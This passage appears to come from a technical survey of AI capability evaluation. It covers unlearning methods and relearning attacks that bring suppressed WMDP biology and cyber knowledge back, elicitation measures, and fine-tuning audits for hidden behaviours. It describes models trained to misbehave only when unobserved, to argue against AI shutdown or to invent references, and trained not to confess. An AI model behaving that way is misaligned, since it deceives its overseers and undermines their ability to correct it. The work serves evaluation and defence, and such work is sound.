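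The simpler estimate requires an earlier version of the model with a known score. No such version exists if the model has hidden the capability from the start, or if its developer filtered the subject out of its training text. An outside evaluator may also lack access to the original model. In these cases, a tampering attack can reveal a capability that nobody had measured, as fine-tuning did with Cedar and Oak.

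## Residual knowledge: hidden in the weights or removed from them

Fine-tuning on biology papers restored most of the performance that the unlearned Llama models had lost on WMDP-Bio, but some of the recovered knowledge may have come from the papers. To know whether unlearning worked, a developer has to distinguish newly learned knowledge from knowledge that was still in the weights, because hidden knowledge can return without anyone supplying it again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defined removal precisely and introduced a test that avoids teaching the model the facts it is tested on.

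### What it means to remove a fact

In their example, a developer trains a model and then applies an unlearning method to make it forget the year the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded, 1948. In an alternative world, the WHO was founded in 1949 and the developer did everything the same way. The developer has removed the fact if nobody could tell from the final weights which world the model came from. The weights may differ because training involves chance, but the difference can't depend on the founding year.

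Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal then means

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Here I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty about Y is one bit. If someone could name the right year from the weights three times out of four, the weights would contain at least 0.19 bits about Y. If they contained zero bits, examining them would not improve on a random guess.

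A model fails this demanding standard if it always avoids the right answer, because anyone can work out the answer from what it avoids. It also fails if it prints nonsense whenever the WHO comes up but still has the date stored in some layer. Deeb and Roger accept that knowledge might be safe in practice without being removed, if it is hard enough to reach. However, they point out that a model's resistance to prompts is hard to measure directly, and that evaluators have tended to overestimate it.

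The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. A model with some general knowledge can rule out that the WHO is a million years old. If it knows that the United Nations dates from 1945, it can guess that a UN agency probably began soon afterwards. Removing the WHO's founding date would leave these clues in place, so the weights would still carry some information about the answer. But general knowledge wouldn't help the model choose between 1948 and 1949.

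### How unlearning methods suppress knowledge

One of the methods that Deeb and Roger tested is gradient difference. It uses a forget set, which contains the facts to unlearn, and a retain set of other text that the model should still handle well. Training lowers the combined loss

*L* = −*L*(forget) + α*L*(retain).

Both terms on the right use the ordinary training loss. The minus sign in the first term makes the forget texts less probable, while the second term keeps the retain texts probable. α sets the balance between the two terms. If α is zero, only the first term remains, and the method is called gradient ascent.

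This loss falls whenever the model gives "1948" a lower probability, whether or not the association between the WHO and 1948 is still in the weights. A small change that stops the association from affecting the output may be enough to lower it.

RMU, the random misdirection method from the benchmark of 65 models, works on activations. The developer picks a layer and a fixed random vector **u**. Training then minimises

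‖**h** − *c***u**‖² on forget texts + α‖**h** − **h**₀‖² on retain texts,

where **h** is the activation at that layer, **h**₀ is what it was before unlearning, and *c* is a scaling factor. On forget texts, later layers receive something close to the same meaningless vector whatever the question, so they can't compute the answer. But if further training stops this scrambling, the rest of the network may work as before.

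Deeb and Roger also tried training the model on false statements, one for each wrong option of a multiple-choice question. They call this method "random incorrect answer".

### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

A developer would have to train many copies of the model in worlds with different facts to calculate the mutual information directly. Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack instead. They take a set of independent facts that the model knows, such as that Pac-Man came out in 1980 and that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. They split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and make the model unlearn both. The attacker then retrains the model on T, and the evaluator scores it on V.

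A model can't work out a Spanish king's date from the date of Pac-Man. If it gets the king's date right after being retrained on Pac-Man's, and does so across many such facts, the dates must still have been in its weights. Retraining on T can recover them because the unlearning suppressed both groups of facts in the same way, so undoing the suppression for one group tends to undo it for the other.

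Researchers had previously retrained models on the forgotten facts themselves and counted the steps until the score returned. This method had no baseline, so if the score returned after 50 steps, the knowledge may have been hidden, or the model may have needed 50 steps to learn the facts again. A developer can also make fine-tuning slower without removing anything. If the training facts are separate from V, the attacker can train for as long as they like without reteaching V. Deeb and Roger tried this on a model trained with representation noising, a method meant to resist fine-tuning. After an extensive search over training settings, the model scored as well as the original model did after retraining.

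The experimenters used four datasets. Years consists of major twentieth-century events and their dates. For MMLU, they sorted the subjects into ten categories with little in common, and used four for T, one for V and five as the retain set. Many WMDP questions use the same facts, so they kept only 785 of its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP-Deduped. Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth, so its facts are independent by design, but the experimenters first had to teach them to the model by fine-tuning. For each dataset, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

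The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so an unlearning method couldn't succeed by suppressing one format. Deeb and Roger ran each test with two choices of V and reported results for the training settings that scored best on V, which slightly favours the attack. As a check, they also retrained a model that had never been trained on the birthdays. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so retraining on T taught it little or nothing about V.

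### Reading the recovery rate

Deeb and Roger measured success with the recovery rate:

(score on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (score on V of the original model after retraining).

The original model is also retrained, because practice with the questions can raise any model's score. Most experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and the main results cover unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. On Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods.

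Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed only because they had to preserve the model's other knowledge. They made RMU so strong on Years that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material.

The recovery rate overstates how much knowledge an attack recovers, because it counts correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% on V after retraining and the unlearned one scores 62%. The recovery rate is 62/70, or 0.89. If we subtract the 25% expected by chance from both scores, the rate falls to 37/45, or 0.82. A model with none of the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 25/70, or 0.36. A recovery rate of 88% therefore means that the attack recovered somewhat less than 88% of the knowledge, though still most of it.

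### Facts added by fine-tuning

The results for Random Birthdays were different. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answer. These two methods may have removed almost all of the knowledge, not just two thirds of it. If the original model knew about 98% of the birthdays, as a similar model did in another of the paper's experiments, then the model that had never seen them would have a recovery rate of about 32%.

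Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than those made in pre-training. If so, tests like TOFU, which teach a model made-up facts and then try to remove them, will make unlearning look better than it is, because developers mostly want to remove things that the model learned in pre-training.

This conclusion rests on one dataset, and a small error in an earlier version of it gave the opposite result. A few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information after unlearning. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to the duplicates. After they replaced these, retraining no longer recovered most of the information for the two methods.

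They also worried that their attack might work only when a model hides a whole category, such as all birthdays. If it hides only particular people's birthdays, training on some of them might not bring back the others. To test this, they built a model that they knew still held the hidden facts, much as other researchers had done with password locks. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the layers until the model scored 98%. Then they froze that half and applied unlearning only to the second, so the facts had to remain in the frozen layers. The retain set was other people's birthdays, which the model had to keep available.

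The model's score fell to 35% on the birthdays it was supposed to forget and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining on T quickly brought the score on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%. So the attack can undo fairly selective hiding, although Deeb and Roger don't know how well this applies to more natural cases.

They expect the attack to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network. A high score on V is therefore good evidence that the facts survived, but a low score doesn't prove they are gone. The test also can't determine whether a developer has removed a skill such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with the rest.

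### Recovery through harmless text

Retraining on T requires some of the forgotten facts, which an attacker may not have. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages not selected for biology. They tested two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU. LLMU is a version of gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other text.

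Doshi and Stickland tested unlearning on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which originally scored 71% on WMDP-Bio. It scored 11% after unlearning with RMU and 3% with LLMU, far below chance, because the models often didn't answer. Fine-tuning on web pages raised these scores to 72% and 73%. This took 1,000 steps, but 100 were enough for a full recovery in most of their experiments. Some of the pages must have mentioned biology, but they can hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of specialised questions. Doshi and Stickland conclude that unlearning trained a filter that stops the model from answering. Rephrased questions, translations and worked examples got past this filter only partly, with a best score of 37% on WMDP-Bio.

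Researchers call this benign relearning. Results on an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested that it works best when the training text is about the forgotten topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that sentence form matters more. They point out that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so some models received more training than others. When they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, most of on-topic text's advantage disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

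Their main experiment used TOFU's biographies of 200 invented authors. They made a Llama 2 model unlearn ten of the authors, then asked it for an author's full name, given a place and date of birth. One set of relearning questions asked for other details about the same ten authors, and a second set asked for the full names of different authors. The second set brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods they tried. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the first set recovered none of the names, while the second restored them in only a few updates. The second set can't have taught the model these names, because only the first set contains them.

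Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the answers, which nearly all begin with a phrase like "The full name of the author is". Unlearning can make the whole answer less probable by suppressing this opening, and they found that it suppressed the opening more than the names. Training on any text with the same opening then restores it, and the model gives the name again. When they had GPT-4o rephrase the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, 50 steps of unlearning were enough to keep the names from returning under the same attack.

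This is convincing for TOFU, where fine-tuning added the facts and the sentences follow a few templates. It applies less clearly to knowledge from pre-training, which appears in every kind of sentence. The evidence from BLUR is also weaker, because its three Harry Potter datasets hardly differ in their similarity to the test questions (between 0.18 and 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1). In Doshi and Stickland's experiments, training on ordinary web pages restored nearly all the suppressed knowledge, even though such pages have little in common with a biology quiz in topic or form. Perhaps the suppression there was so fragile that almost any further training would have disturbed it.

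### The same test on newer methods

The 2024 results cover the unlearning methods of that time. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues applied the test with T and V to several newer methods, using Llama-3.1-8B.

They first looked for the reason why retraining works so well. A model's activations on the forget set vary mostly along a few directions, which they call the dominant components. Unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. Changes along the remaining directions, the minor components, last longer. In a simplified mathematical model of training, the share of a change that *t* steps of retraining will reverse is roughly

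1 − exp(−*c*σ²*t*),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and *c* is a constant. By this formula, when retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with two earlier techniques. MLP breaking pushes the output of the MLP, the second part of each layer, away from its original value. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) filters widely shared directions out of the weight updates. They also tested SAM, which favours weights around which the loss changes slowly.

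Each cell in the table shows the score after unlearning, followed by the score after retraining on T. The score is the average probability that the model gives to the right option, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Method | WMDP, cybersecurity | WMDP, biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no retraining | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% → 57.0% | 29.0% → 69.0% | 46.1% → 64.0% |
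| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 26.6% → 36.9% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

Gradient ascent and RMU fail much as they did in 2024, but the combinations with CIR do far better. With MCU added, the model's score after retraining is 1.4 points above guessing in biology, compared with 39 points for the original model. In cybersecurity it is 6.6 points above guessing, compared with about 33. These models largely kept their general abilities, scoring between 63.8% and 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original.

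CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, adding MCU to MLP breaking only lowers the cybersecurity score after retraining from 55.8% to 52.0%. With CIR, SAM does better than MCU in cybersecurity and worse on the other two tests. These differences may not mean much, because Xiao and colleagues started from 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions and held out a fifth of each for V, or about 41 and 29. They also don't report how the original model does after retraining, so we can't calculate the recovery rate as Deeb and Roger define it. The original model would probably have improved, since the model unlearned by gradient ascent ended up five points above it in biology.

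The full combination also held up fairly well on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. After retraining, they scored between 24% and 29% on the two WMDP tests, except for Qwen's 36% in cybersecurity. Xiao and colleagues also attacked the unlearned Llama model by training it to reproduce the original model's activations on T. It then scored only 28.7% in cybersecurity and 28.0% in biology. This attack is a useful test because it directly targets what the unlearning changed, though a real attacker who had the original model wouldn't need it.

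A method that holds up against prompts may not hold up against fine-tuning. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, August 2026) presents a method that makes the model's predictions on forget texts more uncertain until they are uncertain enough. It did well on TOFU against rephrased questions and adversarial prompts. But after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, its combined score for forgetting and general ability fell by 69% on average, compared with 61% for the main rival method. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suspect that their training changes the model only just enough to suppress the forgotten text. Some of the drop may come from reteaching, because the attack trained on the same facts it then tested, and a model that had never seen those facts would also have learned some of them.

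It is still unclear whether the best of the newer methods remove knowledge or only hide it better. By Xiao and colleagues' own formula, retraining can still reverse changes along minor components, but slowly. They also argue that these changes are specific to individual texts, so retraining on T gives no consistent signal about how to undo the changes for V. But this is close to the case in which Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail, where a method hides each fact separately. One way to find out would be to repeat the frozen-layer experiment with MCU and CIR. The birthdays would certainly still be in the weights, so if retraining on T couldn't recover them, a low score for these methods would be weak evidence of removal.

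## Eliciting a capability or teaching it

With enough data and computing power, a developer can teach a language model almost any skill that a network of its size can learn. A high score after fine-tuning may therefore overstate what the model could do beforehand. Deeb and Roger's test with unrelated facts avoids this problem, but it doesn't work for skills such as programming. For skills, researchers have instead tried to measure how much training an improvement requires. A model that already has the ability should need only a few examples to start showing it, many fewer than a model that lacks it would need to learn it.

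### Thin wrappers over old abilities

Research on what fine-tuning does inside a network gives some reason to expect such a difference. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models whose abilities they had chosen. They built some with Tracr, which converts a short program into network weights, and trained others on strings generated by made-up grammars.

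In one task, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model that could count one letter in a string to count another. They sometimes added a regularity to the training data that allowed a shortcut. Suppose the old letter is *a*, the new one is *b*, and every training string contains exactly three more *b*s than *a*s. The model can then get every answer right by counting the *a*s as before and adding three. A model that does this computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* is the original ability and *g* is a small extra step that they call a wrapper.

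In one set of experiments, when a model already had a relevant ability, fine-tuning usually left it largely intact and added a wrapper on top of it. The wrapper often occupied so little of the network that deleting a few weights or neurons made the model return to its old task. Without deletion, a simple linear formula applied to the activations could still recover the old answers. Retraining a model on some of its original data brought the old ability back after a few steps. Experiments on a language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, supported these results.

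Wrappers would explain why the unlearned Llama models regained their biology scores so quickly, since further training would only have to disable them. However, this explanation applies only when pre-training has already supplied a relevant ability. Jain and colleagues also studied only fine-tuning with small training steps, often ten to a thousand times smaller than in pre-training. More aggressive training, or training on a subject that is new to the model, may well change more than a wrapper.

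A wrapper can also make a fine-tuned model look more capable than it is. The model that adds three to the number of *a*s will fail on any string that doesn't have exactly three more *b*s than *a*s. An evaluator who tested it only on strings like those in the training data would wrongly conclude that it had learned to count *b*s.

### Excess description length

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a measure, in bits, of how much a model learns from its training examples that also helps it with new ones. They start from the ordinary training loss, which is −log₂ *p* bits on an example where the model gives the correct answer a probability of *p*. The loss is 1 bit when the probability is one half, 2 bits when it is a quarter, and almost zero when the model is nearly certain of the correct answer.

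The unit comes from data compression. Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only one of them has the answers. She sends him the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, which is shorter for more probable answers. They both train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, and then she sends the next one. The total length of her messages is the sum of the losses. He ends up with an exact copy of her fine-tuned model without her sending any weights.

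Some of those bits taught the model something of general use, and the rest described details that no amount of training would have made predictable. To separate the two, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the finished model would still need for the same number of new examples:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*.

EDL stands for excess description length, ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* just before the model first trains on it, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

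Suppose a model's losses on four training examples are 2.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits, and its final test loss is 0.1. The losses add up to 2.8 bits, and subtracting 4 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 2.4 bits. Suppose another model's loss falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.1 over 1,000 examples. Its average loss is 1.05 bits, so the sum is about 1,050, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of about 950 bits. Both models begin and end with the same loss, but the second absorbed about 400 times as much information. This suggests that training taught the second model the capability but only elicited what the first could already do.

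The pattern also appears in how EDL grows with the amount of data. The table gives the EDL for these two imaginary models if training stops early, using the loss on the next example as the test loss.

| Model | Training examples | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 1 | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Fast learner | 2 | 2.1 bits | 1.05 bits |
| Fast learner | 4 | 2.4 bits | 0.6 bits |
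| Slow learner | 10 | 0.1 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Slow learner | 100 | 10 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Slow learner | 1,000 | 950 bits | 0.95 bits |

According to Donoway and colleagues, EDL per example falls from the start when fine-tuning elicits a capability, because the first examples produce nearly all the improvement. When fine-tuning teaches a capability, EDL per example can rise for a while, because early examples help little until the model has seen enough of the subject.

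EDL per example eventually falls, though. Suppose a task requires a hundred pieces of knowledge, each example teaches one of them at random, and the model's loss is one bit higher on any piece it hasn't been taught. By their formula, EDL per example is about 0.05 bits after 10 examples, peaks at 0.30 after about 180 and drops to 0.10 after 1,000, when most examples repeat pieces already taught. An evaluator who began with 1,000 examples would see only the falling part of the curve and might mistake teaching for elicitation. Evaluators therefore have to include very small amounts of data in their measurements.

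### How one example can be enough

A single example can unlock a capability because training may only have to select among abilities the model already has. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?". One example shows which kind of response the trainer wants. If a model had eight equally likely ways of responding and the example fitted only one of them, the example would remove three bits of uncertainty, since 2³ = 8. Sending the example would also take three bits, because the model gave that response a probability of one eighth.

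The mutual information between a label and the underlying rule can't exceed the label's entropy, so Donoway and colleagues are wrong when they go further and say it can be large even if that entropy is small. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit on average, although a particular answer can provide more if the model had assigned it a low probability.

The correct version also fits the password-locked models better, since unlocking them took far more multiple-choice answers than complete programs.

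Memorising the training answers doesn't raise EDL. If the answers to a four-option test are random, each one takes 2 bits to encode when it first appears in training, and new ones still take 2 bits after training, so EDL is about zero. EDL can become negative if the model trains for so long that it gets worse on new examples. Evaluators can check their measurement by shuffling the answers, training again, and confirming that EDL falls to about zero.

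### Format, rare questions and training speed

The answer format can make teaching look like elicitation. Suppose the training answers all begin with "The answer is", and this phrase adds 10 bits to the loss the first time and nothing afterwards. That averages 10 bits per example if there is one example, but only 1 bit if there are ten. The total loss per example therefore falls as examples are added, as it would in elicitation, even if the model hasn't learned anything about the subject. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself, or teaching the format separately first.

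Rare questions have the opposite problem, because the model can learn a lot about them with little effect on the average. If training lowers the loss from 2 bits to zero on a subject that makes up 1% of the test, the average loss falls by 0.02 bits. An evaluator worried about a narrow hazardous subject could easily miss this change in a broad science test, and should measure EDL on that subject alone.

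EDL also depends on the training algorithm. If we trained the fast learner from the table with smaller steps, its loss might take 20 examples to fall steadily from 2.0 to 0.1, and its EDL would be about 19 bits instead of 2.4. The model would have the same hidden ability in both cases. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise using the same algorithm for every model in a comparison. The comparison may still be misleading if a developer has trained one of the models to resist fine-tuning, since that could raise its EDL without removing any knowledge. A measured EDL is an amount of information that was enough with one training method, and a better method might need less.

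A low EDL with a big improvement doesn't prove that the model had the relevant knowledge, either. For instance, a model could probably learn to choose the longest option from very little data. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL can't distinguish understanding from pattern matching or the use of statistical regularities.

EDL is also hard to apply to the most effective attacks on the unlearned Llama models. Che and colleagues trained the models on biology papers and tested them on multiple-choice questions, but EDL requires the training and test examples to come from the same source. It would measure how much better the models had become at predicting biology papers if applied to this training data.

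### Experiments with few bits and few parameters

*Bits That Count*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies EDL to real language models. It reports that in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough to unlock a large share of a model's best performance, while teaching a model to do comparably well took orders of magnitude more information. The experiments covered several model families and sizes, with tasks ranging from arithmetic and reading comprehension to science questions and complex multi-step reasoning.

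Donoway and colleagues summarise the results of a companion paper, which is probably this one. Its experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on TinyStories. In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured how it learned the target task. This preparation changed the learning pattern from teaching to elicitation and reduced the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers controlled the earlier training, this is better evidence than a comparison between tasks, which could differ in many other ways.

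The experiments also measured how much information a small set of trainable weights can absorb before training only those weights does worse than full fine-tuning. The threshold was roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight for elicitation and more than 1 bit per trained weight for teaching. Donoway and colleagues say they have no theory that explains these thresholds.

An earlier paper by Donoway and others, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), counted trained weights instead of bits. The researchers chose weights at random, trained only those, and measured

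(score after training − original score) / (score after full fine-tuning − original score).

Training just 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of this gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The recovered share followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained weights grew. This pattern held across tasks and model families, including models trained to reason at length.

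At 16 bits each, 100 weights take up 200 bytes, about as much as thirty words of plain text. A change that small can't contain a programming course, so any skill that appears must come almost entirely from the other weights. It could still contain a rule for formatting answers or a trick for multiple-choice tests. The starting model had only been pre-trained, and such models often don't answer questions in the expected form. Some of the first 50% may therefore come from learning the format, which would make the result less surprising.

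The paper describes its figures as upper bounds on the minimum number of weights required, because someone who selected the weights carefully might need even fewer. The figures show how few weights can be enough to raise a score, but not how many it would take to teach a model something it doesn't know. To estimate that, an evaluator needs a comparison with a model that lacks the ability.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

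Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) make such comparisons in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, though for behaviour rather than capability. Almost any modern chatbot can write a reply that flatters the user. The researchers wanted to find out whether a particular model tends to do so in situations that an auditor hasn't thought of.

The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and trains the model on them for about 100 steps, updating only a randomly chosen fraction *p* of the trainable weights. Every ten steps, the model responds to new prompts, and another language model grades how strongly each response shows the behaviour. The auditor repeats this for several values of *p* and divides each final score by the score from training all the trainable weights:

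recovered share = (score with fraction *p*) / (score with all of them).

The auditor then repeats this with a control, which can be a similar model believed not to have the behaviour or the same model trained on examples of an unrelated behaviour. A model with the hidden behaviour should reach a high score with a smaller fraction of its weights than the control.

Kane and colleagues made five versions of Qwen3-8B that behaved badly only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the output. One left out obvious safety warnings, and another argued against shutting down AI systems. Each had a control trained to behave well throughout. Ten prompting attacks did not distinguish the two groups, but they were designed to get the models to admit to or describe the behaviour, not to display it. When the researchers trained 5% of the weights on examples without that cue, every misbehaving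 model scored higher than its control.

They also trained each of the five models on each of the five behaviours. In four of the models, training 5% of the weights brought out the model's own hidden behaviour almost as fully as training all of them, but this was not true of the other behaviours. This comparison is useful because all five models had been through the same kind of training, whereas a comparison with an ordinary model leaves open whether any previous fine-tuning would make a model easier to change.

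### AuditBench, Gemma and Qwen

AuditBench is a collection of models that other researchers trained to have hidden behaviours and then trained not to confess them. Kane and colleagues tested 13 of these models in advance and kept the 7 that clearly showed their behaviour when given suitable prompts. Under criteria they had registered before the test, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of these prompts, and its rate had to exceed that of the original Qwen3-14B by more than 20 percentage points even at the low end of the confidence interval.

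The training examples were related to each hidden behaviour but didn't match it. For example, one model invented references when asked for sources on AI safety, and Kane and colleagues trained it on examples that added a wrong author to a paper whose real authors were in the prompt. Their method distinguished all seven models from Qwen3-14B, most clearly with 10% to 20% of the weights in the LoRA adapter. But they had selected the models for strong behaviour, and the six they left out included subtler ones, such as a model with a slight bias towards Russian interests. Even for strongly misbehaving models, seven successes out of seven are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%.

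The researchers then studied behaviours that nobody had put into the models on purpose. Google's Gemma3-27b-it tends to express something like emotional distress when it keeps failing at a task. After training 5% of the adapter, the model's recovered share was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for both answering in Greek and constantly mentioning birds.

The 0.89 overstates the result. Gemma scored 15 out of 100 for distress before any training, 35 with 5% of the adapter, and 39 with all of it, so subtracting the starting score gives a share of 20/24, or 0.83. Training the whole adapter had also raised the score to 61 at an earlier step, and using that peak instead lowers the share to 20/46, or 0.43. The difference from Greek and birds remains large either way, because both scored below 1 out of 100.

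The test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B doesn't have this problem, because the model scored at most 1 on all three behaviours beforehand. In an earlier large automated search, another team found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at the user (about a million attempts) or recommend hard drugs (about 920,000 attempts). Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adapter on 500 examples of each behaviour. The recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

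The agreement with the prompt search is encouraging, but there is another possible explanation. Developers train models hard not to abuse users or recommend drugs, but perhaps much less hard not to overstate what they have done. A false claim about running code also sounds like an ordinary helpful reply, so the model may need to change less to produce one. The AuditBench experiment avoids this problem by using the same examples with different models.

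### Why training all the weights erases the difference

Neither the target model nor the control learns anything if too few weights are trainable, and both learn the behaviour if too many are. In the Qwen experiment, lashing out appeared when the researchers trained 10% of the adapter, and recommending drugs appeared at 15%. Training the whole adapter taught the model all three behaviours.

Part of this follows from the arithmetic, since the recovered share is 1 for every model when *p* is 100%. But in the experiments on Qwen3-8B, the difference in raw scores was also greatest at an intermediate fraction, between 3% and 10% for most behaviours. Kane and colleagues don't explain why. One likely reason is that a model with a hidden behaviour needs only a small change to extend it to more situations, while the control has to learn the behaviour from scratch, which a tight limit on the trainable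 weights prevents. If the limit is loose enough, a few hundred blatant examples can teach the behaviour to any capable model, and the final score no longer depends on whether the model already had it.

The same reasoning applies to estimates of capability. Full fine-tuning is useful for making a cautious estimate of what a model could do after an attack, but it is a poor way to find out what the model could already do.

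The right fraction varies, and an auditor doesn't know it in advance. The hidden laziness in one Qwen3-8B model showed up most clearly with 10% to 50% of the weights. For Gemma's distress, Kane and colleagues describe 5% as sufficient in one comparison and 15% to 25% as necessary in another. An auditor who tries seven fractions and reports the one with the biggest gap will sometimes find a gap by chance.

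Kane and colleagues list other limits. They haven't established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm, and they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The auditor must already suspect the behaviour in order to supply examples of it, and it isn't clear how closely those examples must resemble the actual behaviour. A positive result also doesn't show which situations trigger the behaviour.

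They didn't test whether the method works for capabilities. A natural way to test this would be to train 5% of an adapter on questions about independent biology facts in two models, one that has unlearned biology and one that never learned it.

### A difference of degree

The experiments found large gaps between elicitation and teaching, often a factor of 10 to 100, but these don't necessarily mean that the two are separate processes, because most of the experiments compared clear cases. For example, they compared a model that had been taught multiplication beforehand with one that hadn't, and there must be models in between that have only partly learned it.

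In the example with a hundred pieces of knowledge, if each missing piece takes one bit to learn, a model that lacks all of them will eventually absorb 100 bits. One that lacks fifty will absorb 50, and one that lacks ten will absorb 10. The formula has no point at which teaching becomes elicitation.

Real tasks probably also involve a mixture of eliciting and teaching. A model may know most of the biology in a test but not the most specialised facts. Another may be able to carry out every step of a cyberattack but never have put the steps together, and a handful of complete examples might be enough to make it do so. Whether that model already had the capability depends partly on the definition, but an evaluator can measure how many examples it needed. Reporting the score together with the data and training used to reach it is therefore usually more informative than labelling the result as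 elicitation or teaching.

### When an attacker can teach as well

A model that learns a dangerous skill in an afternoon of fine-tuning may be as useful to an attacker who has its weights as one that already had the skill hidden. An evaluator estimating what such an attacker could achieve should therefore count the whole score after fine-tuning, including whatever the fine-tuning taught.

The distinction still affects what data an attacker needs. Eliciting a capability may require only one good example or, as with the unlearned Llama models, some ordinary web pages. Teaching it requires material that contains the missing knowledge, and an attacker who already has that material gains less from the model. Collecting the material may also be the hardest part of the attack, especially for skills that few people have.

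Users who can only send prompts mostly can't use skills that an evaluator's fine-tuning taught the model. They may also be unable to unlock a capability that takes only a few bits of training to elicit, because training can disable a wrapper that no known prompt fully gets past, as it seems to have done in Doshi and Stickland's experiments.

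## The worst case for an attacker with a given budget

How much an attacker with a model's weights can elicit from it or teach it depends on what they can afford.

### A worst case for each budget

Let *W*(*b*) be the highest score that an attacker with budget *b* could get from a model. The budget covers the training data the attacker can collect, the computing power they can pay for, their skill, and the tools they can connect to the model. *W* never falls as the budget grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can do anything that one with a smaller budget can. An attacker who can only prompt the model gets whatever score prompting yields, while one with unlimited resources could train a better model from scratch without using this one. "Worst-case capability" could therefore mean anything between these extremes unless the evaluator specifies a budget.

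Researchers have assumed very different budgets. The ten-example attack that removed GPT-3.5's refusals cost less than $0.20, whereas OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing when it tested gpt-oss-120b. Computing power can't always make up for a lack of other resources. For example, an attacker with plenty of processor time but no biologist may be unable to tell good training examples from bad ones.

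An evaluator's score is only a lower bound on what attackers with the same budget could elicit, but it probably overestimates what attackers with much smaller budgets could. An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate therefore needs a generous budget and a clear description of the attackers whose budgets it should exceed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls more detailed profiles of potential attackers an underexplored opportunity.

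### The attacker that OpenAI assumed

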